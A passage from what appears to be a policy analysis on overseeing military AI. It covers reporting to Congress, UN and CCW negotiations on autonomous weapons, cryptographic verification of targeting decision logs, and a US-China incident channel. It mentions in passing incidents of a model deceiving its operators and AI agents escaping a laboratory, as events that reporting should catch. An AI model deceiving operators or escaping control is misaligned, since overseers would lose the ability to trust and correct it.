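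An unclassified report with a classified annex has a better record. The Senate Intelligence Committee finished a study of the CIA's treatment of prisoners in December 2012. The full text, about 6,700 pages, stayed secret, but after two years of argument over deletions the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. Six months later the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit interrogators to the methods in an Army manual, and the limit became law in the NDAA for fiscal year 2016. President Obama had already imposed a similar rule by executive order, so the law mainly stopped a later president from cancelling it alone. The Senate committee is trying to write the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons into law for the same purpose.

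Other things also influenced that vote, including the support of John McCain, who had survived torture as a prisoner of war. But the public summary let senators debate the evidence openly, which a closed briefing would not have allowed. The test report on the Army's goggles influenced Congress in a similar way. It gave legislators a number, and they could respond by withholding money.

The influence of draft statutory text is the easiest to trace, because anyone can compare the proposal with the bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the NDAA to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee approved the bill in June. Committee approval is a real result, though it does not make the provision law.

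Congress may also enact a weaker version of a proposal. In 2023 several legislators proposed a ban on spending money to let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the ban, but it did include a statement of policy in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which is much easier to ignore than a ban on spending. Under that policy, AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

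Combining these forms is probably best. Researchers could publish a short unclassified report with one important number, attach a paragraph of statutory text to address the problem, and offer cleared staff a briefing or annex with the details. The report should have the most worrying finding on its first page. If researchers have only an hour with a committee's staff, the statutory text is likely to be most useful, because staff can put it in a bill that afternoon.

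### The case against more reporting

Each report creates another copy of a secret, and a central repository of AI failures would be a very attractive target. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A foreign military that obtained a list of unfixed flaws in American targeting software could use it immediately.

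This is a good reason to divide the information. The repository could hold the type of fault, the date and a contact, while each programme kept the details that would let an enemy exploit it. Someone searching for camera faults would still find the right people to call. Congress also rarely needs details such as the coordinates of a misplaced site.

Reports also take time that engineers could spend on repairs. Gillibrand's bill would make suppliers report *attempts* by foreign adversaries to gain access, and large technology companies face these constantly. If eight suppliers each detected three a day, the Pentagon would receive 168 reports a week and have to notify Congress about each one. An alert about a model deceiving its operators could easily be overlooked among them. The Pentagon's guidance could prevent this by setting a threshold for serious attempts and letting suppliers report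 the rest in a monthly total. Reports of dangerous model behaviour should stay separate, since they are probably much rarer.

A strict duty to report faults can also discourage suppliers from looking for them, because suppliers only have to report the faults they find. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA rather than to the regulator that can suspend their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. Congress could offer similar protection to suppliers that report faults early, but not to those that hide them.

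The argument from executive authority is harder to settle. Presidents of both parties have claimed a constitutional power to control national security information and to keep some advice confidential. On 20 November 2026, Trump extended these claims to all federal contractors through Executive Order 14438, which requires them to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that the White House or the agency involved considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

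The companies that supply AI for classified networks are federal contractors, so Trump's contractor order applies to them. If a congressional committee asked OpenAI what its filters had flagged on a classified network, the company would have to tell the White House before answering. The order sets no deadline for a reply, so the White House could stall an inquiry without formally refusing it. Lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* are unsure whether the order covers requests from the GAO, which audits the Pentagon's AI projects.

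The White House argues that officials will share less with contractors if they can't rely on confidentiality, and that government programmes will suffer. This argument has some merit, because an engineer can't repair a model on a classified network unless officials describe the failure frankly, and they may be less frank if they expect a committee to quote them in its report.

But a cleared committee, unlike the public, can hear the evidence in a closed session. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). Tillipman considers it unconstitutional. Congress can still issue subpoenas, so a supplier could face contempt proceedings for staying silent and lose its contracts for answering. Until a court rules,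 most suppliers will probably wait for instructions. Those may take a while, because the order depends on further guidance to agencies and sets no date for it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026).

S. 4656 would partly avoid this problem because suppliers would report to the Pentagon, which would have a legal duty to inform Congress. The committees would still depend on the Pentagon's summary, and the executive order would apply if they asked the supplier a follow-up question.

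Congress can respond by attaching conditions to funding. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget for the defence secretary's office until the committees received, among other things, unedited video of American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. The Senate's FY27 version also limits some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Congress could similarly hold back part of an AI programme's budget until it receives the programme's incident reports, without needing any documents from the supplier.

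## Informing international bodies

No international body can withhold money from the Pentagon until it answers a question, as Congress can. The large UN forums also can't hold a classified briefing, because American, Russian and Chinese delegates sit in the same room. Researchers can tell these forums only what is safe to make public, such as experiments on public models and sanitised summaries. The audience is often a diplomat who follows several treaties and has no engineer to ask.

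### Which forum can hear what

Researchers who want to warn governments about software like Major Lind's also need a forum whose remit covers it.

| Forum | What it covers | What it can produce | Could it take up Lind's software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Particular weapons, including those that select and engage targets | Binding protocols, if no party objects | Mostly not, because Lind approves each target |
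| First Committee of the UN General Assembly | Disarmament and security, including military AI | Resolutions that do not bind states | Yes |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Any military use of AI | Voluntary declarations | Yes |
| UN Security Council | Threats to international peace | Binding decisions, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Yes, but a permanent member could veto any decision |

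The CCW is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Lind's software probably doesn't meet this definition, because she approves each target it proposes, even if she has only ten seconds to do so. It would meet the definition if her command removed her approval and connected the software directly to a missile. Captain Hale's fuel planner and Colonel Dray's surveillance would not meet it with or without human approval.

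Delegates could still bring some decision-support systems into the discussion by arguing that a ten-second approval isn't real human control. A researcher could help them by measuring what share of a system's wrong proposals a reviewer rejects in the time allowed.

Some UN work on AI does not cover military use. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution explicitly excludes military use, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

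### The General Assembly and the REAIM summits

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

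The resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Non-governmental organisations attended as well as states, which gave researchers a way to take part. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had to write a factual summary of the discussion for the First Committee, but the summary does not set any rules.

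The committee's debate in October covered decision support as well as autonomous weapons. Pakistan pointed out that armies already use AI to identify targets. The United States replied that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

In December 2025, the General Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

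The American, British and French governments have all said that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their votes don't show that they plan to automate a launch, because the resolution covers more than that decision. It also covers command and communications systems, which include the networks that carry warnings and orders. A government could sincerely promise that humans will decide whether to launch and still reject outside rules on software that sorts radar data.

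The REAIM summits take place outside the UN. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "blueprint for action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined to join. The declaration covers human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

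The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. Because no single state can block a REAIM text, the process is a good place to try out ideas such as a common form for weapons reviews. But governments with some of the most advanced military AI can stay out.

### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. Both companies have supplied models for classified networks, so the two men knew a lot about the technology and had a commercial interest in how governments treat it. But they were poorly placed to describe its wartime use, because Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with Claude and OpenAI can't repeat classified details to foreign diplomats.

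The Council's members disagreed about what to do. CNews reports that the American representative opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility" to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers preserve their technological lead. But China had declined to endorse even the voluntary declaration in A Coruña, so its support for cooperation doesn't mean it would accept limits on its own weapons.

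The Council discussed technology and conflict again on 24 November. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, told it that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). This wording is broad enough to include Lind's software. But the United States, Russia and China can each veto a Council decision, so briefing it is more likely to attract attention than to produce a rule.

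### The CCW conference of November 2026

The main decision of the year came from the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, 163 states in the First Committee had voted for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported the vote and a draft plan by Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol.

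The figure of 163 does not measure support for a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. In Geneva, nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The CCW works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. After five days of talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, its 128 parties agreed to start work on an international instrument over the next two years. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, gives the replacement as "elaborate", while Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives it as "develop". Both words may translate the French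 *élaborer*.

The legal status of the instrument is still undecided. A group of governmental experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The parties would then have to decide by consensus what to do with the recommendation. By the end of 2028, they could have a treaty, guidelines or no agreement.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished, binding instrument by the end of 2026. The result is better than another round of open-ended talks, but the states that oppose binding rules conceded very little.

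### Supporters, opponents and the Red Cross

Supporters want binding rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a protocol within a year. Before states adopted a mandate, Stop Killer Robots said they should reject any that lacked a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". It called the mandate they adopted "watered-down".

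The United States and Russia led the opposition. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds Israel and says the three objected mainly to a binding result. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, emphasizes Russia's role more. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia both prefer voluntary guidelines.

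The ICRC wants binding rules too, but its paper for the conference states that the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC would prohibit those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest.

 The ICRC also argues that clear rules would spare developers expensive redesigns.

Researchers could help most with defining "unpredictable", which requires a numerical threshold because no weapon is perfectly predictable. Delegates might, for example, require armies to show that a weapon attacks the wrong kind of object in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials, tested separately in every environment where they plan to use it.

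The strongest argument against a binding treaty is that states could cheat without anyone noticing, so it would restrain only the honest ones. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has no inspectors either, yet such weapons have not become a normal part of war. That ban was easier to keep because armies had less use for the weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons looks harder to keep, since many armies expect to gain a great deal from them.

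Supporters could also write their own treaty outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the consensus rule, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

### Why secret software is hard to check

During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, but counting drones wouldn't reveal how many of them choose their own targets, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with a different setting. That setting could be changed after an inspection, so an inspector who watches a human approve every shot learns little about how the drone will operate later.

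To learn more, the inspector would need the software, the model and the test results. But a rival with the same material could search for a netting pattern that makes the model miss a truck. And because neural networks are so opaque, giving away these secrets would not prove that the state's weapon behaves well.

Governments can offer more limited evidence instead.

| What a state offers | What others learn | Cost in secrets | What remains unproven |
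|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The rules its commanders should follow | Almost none | Whether they follow them |
| The method of its weapons reviews | What its lawyers and testers ask | Small | Whether a particular review was any good |
| A declaration on nuclear launch | That a human is supposed to decide | Almost none | How much AI influences the decision |
| An incident hotline | Its explanation of a dangerous event | Moderate | Whether the explanation is true |
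| Inspection of records | What it wrote down about particular decisions | Large, unless it opens only a few | Whether the records are complete and true |

Published policies, such as the American directive on autonomous weapons, are useful mainly because other governments can see when the rules change.

Sharing the method of weapons reviews probably offers the most benefit for the secrecy given up. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would be unlawful, but not to publish the result. The United States hasn't joined it but carries out reviews under its own policy. Any government could publish a blank copy of its review form without revealing any weapons, and a smaller army with no procedure of its own could copy it. The form should show how large a software update must be to require a new review, and whether the lawyers examine decision-support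 software, which may not count as a weapon if it only gives advice.

Declarations on nuclear launch are easy to make and hard to check. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could abide by that declaration while taking advice from a model like the ones that escalated in simulated crises. The declaration still has some value, because an officer who receives a plan to automate a launch can cite it when objecting.

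### A fingerprint for decision logs

Inspecting records would give outsiders the most information, and cryptography can reduce how much a state has to reveal. Suppose Lind's government claims that a human reviews every target and agrees to let an inspector from a neutral country check the logs a year later. Somebody could rewrite the logs in the meantime.

The government could use a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

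1. Whenever Lind approves or rejects a site, the system records the site, the software's label, her decision and the time she took.
2. The system adds a long random number to the record and calculates a fingerprint. Without the random number, a spy who could narrow a record down to a million possible versions could fingerprint all of them and look for the match.
3. At midnight the system joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until only one is left. If Lind's command made 1,024 decisions that day, this takes ten rounds.
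4. The government publishes the final fingerprint, which tells a reader nothing about the sites.
5. A year later, the inspector asks for record 700. The government hands over the record, its random number and the ten other fingerprints needed to repeat the calculation. If the inspector gets the published fingerprint, record 700 has not changed since that midnight. The other 1,023 records stay secret.

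The inspector must choose the records, because the government would choose favorable ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 records show that Lind approved a site in under two seconds. If the inspector opens 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 95%.

This method is useful after a disaster, when people are most tempted to rewrite a log. If a missile hit a school and a commander later changed the record to show a longer review, the record would no longer match its fingerprint.

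It does not prove that the log is complete. The command could remove 100 embarrassing decisions from the log before midnight, or make them on another system that keeps no log. Numbering the records would not solve this, because the command could number them after removing some.

The method doesn't prove that the records are true either. If the system records a two-second approval as a ten-minute review, the false record still gets a valid fingerprint, and so does a record that gives the wrong coordinates by mistake. Publishing a fingerprint every minute would leave less time to fabricate records, but it wouldn't stop a system set up to produce false ones.

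The inspector can catch some omissions with evidence that the government doesn't control. If satellite photographs and witnesses show that a missile hit a warehouse on 9 May, the inspector can ask for the record of that strike. If none exists, either the log is incomplete or the command chose the target in some other way, and the government has to explain which. This works only for decisions with visible results, so it wouldn't reveal a missing record for a site that Lind wrongly approved but nobody bombed.

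The government may also refuse to open a record because doing so would expose a spy. That will sometimes be a good reason, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how many refusals the inspector will accept.

### Warhead inspections that hide the design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, without learning how the warhead works.

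In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check whether an object is a real warhead, without revealing its design, by comparing it with a warhead already accepted as genuine. The inspectors fire neutrons through both, and detectors on the far side count how many get through. Those counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that hides them.

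Suppose 300 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at one spot and reach the detector behind it. The owner preloads that detector with a count of 700, so it finishes at 1,000, and preloads every other detector to finish at 1,000 too, apart from small random variation. The inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and never learn the 300. If a fake lets 450 through at the same spot, the detector finishes at about 1,150, which reveals the fake.

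The owner could cheat by loading the detectors so that a fake would pass. To prevent this, the owner prepares two supposedly identical sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the object in question. An owner who prepares one dishonest set has a 50% chance of going undetected in one round, but only about a 3% chance over five rounds (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

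Comparing two pieces of software is much easier than comparing two warheads, since matching fingerprints show that two copies of a model are the same. But a match is less useful for a targeting model, because the inspector wants to know how the model behaves, not just whether it is the same as a genuine one, which is enough for a warhead.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden model gave a certain answer to a certain question. A government could use one to prove that its secret model scored 98% on an inspector's test without handing over the model. For a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. The inspector would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one on the government's drones, perhaps by picking a drone at random and reading its memory. Few armies would agree to that, and technicians could install a different model after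 the inspection.

Existing inspection rules show how difficult the negotiation would be. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a state protect its secrets during a challenge inspection by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors can still look for nerve gas under those conditions, but they couldn't check targeting software without access to the computers running it.

### The US–China incident channel

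A hotline requires less trust than an inspection, because each government chooses what to say. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

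The names may differ only for reasons of prestige, but the difference could affect the agenda. Talks about superintelligence might leave out an ordinary program that makes errors such as placing a fuel depot in a lake. The next exchange was due by November, but by early December there was no clear public sign of what it had produced.

The channel's value depends on what the two governments count as an incident. A narrow definition might cover only AI agents that escape from a laboratory. A broader one would include a military drone that flies towards the other side's ship because of a software fault. A quick message about the drone could prevent a battle, even if the sender revealed nothing about the model.

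If one military warned another that a software fault was making its drone behave unexpectedly, the officers receiving the warning couldn't verify that explanation, and a government could blame software for a deliberate provocation. The officers could still watch whether the drone turned back when the warning said it would. A useful warning would therefore include the drone's position, what it will probably do next, whether anyone can still control it, and when its fuel will run out. The two militaries could agree on this list now, without discussing how any weapon works.

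The two governments would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A message can also reach a government without reaching the officers who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea. The two governments should rehearse the call with the officers who would be on watch.
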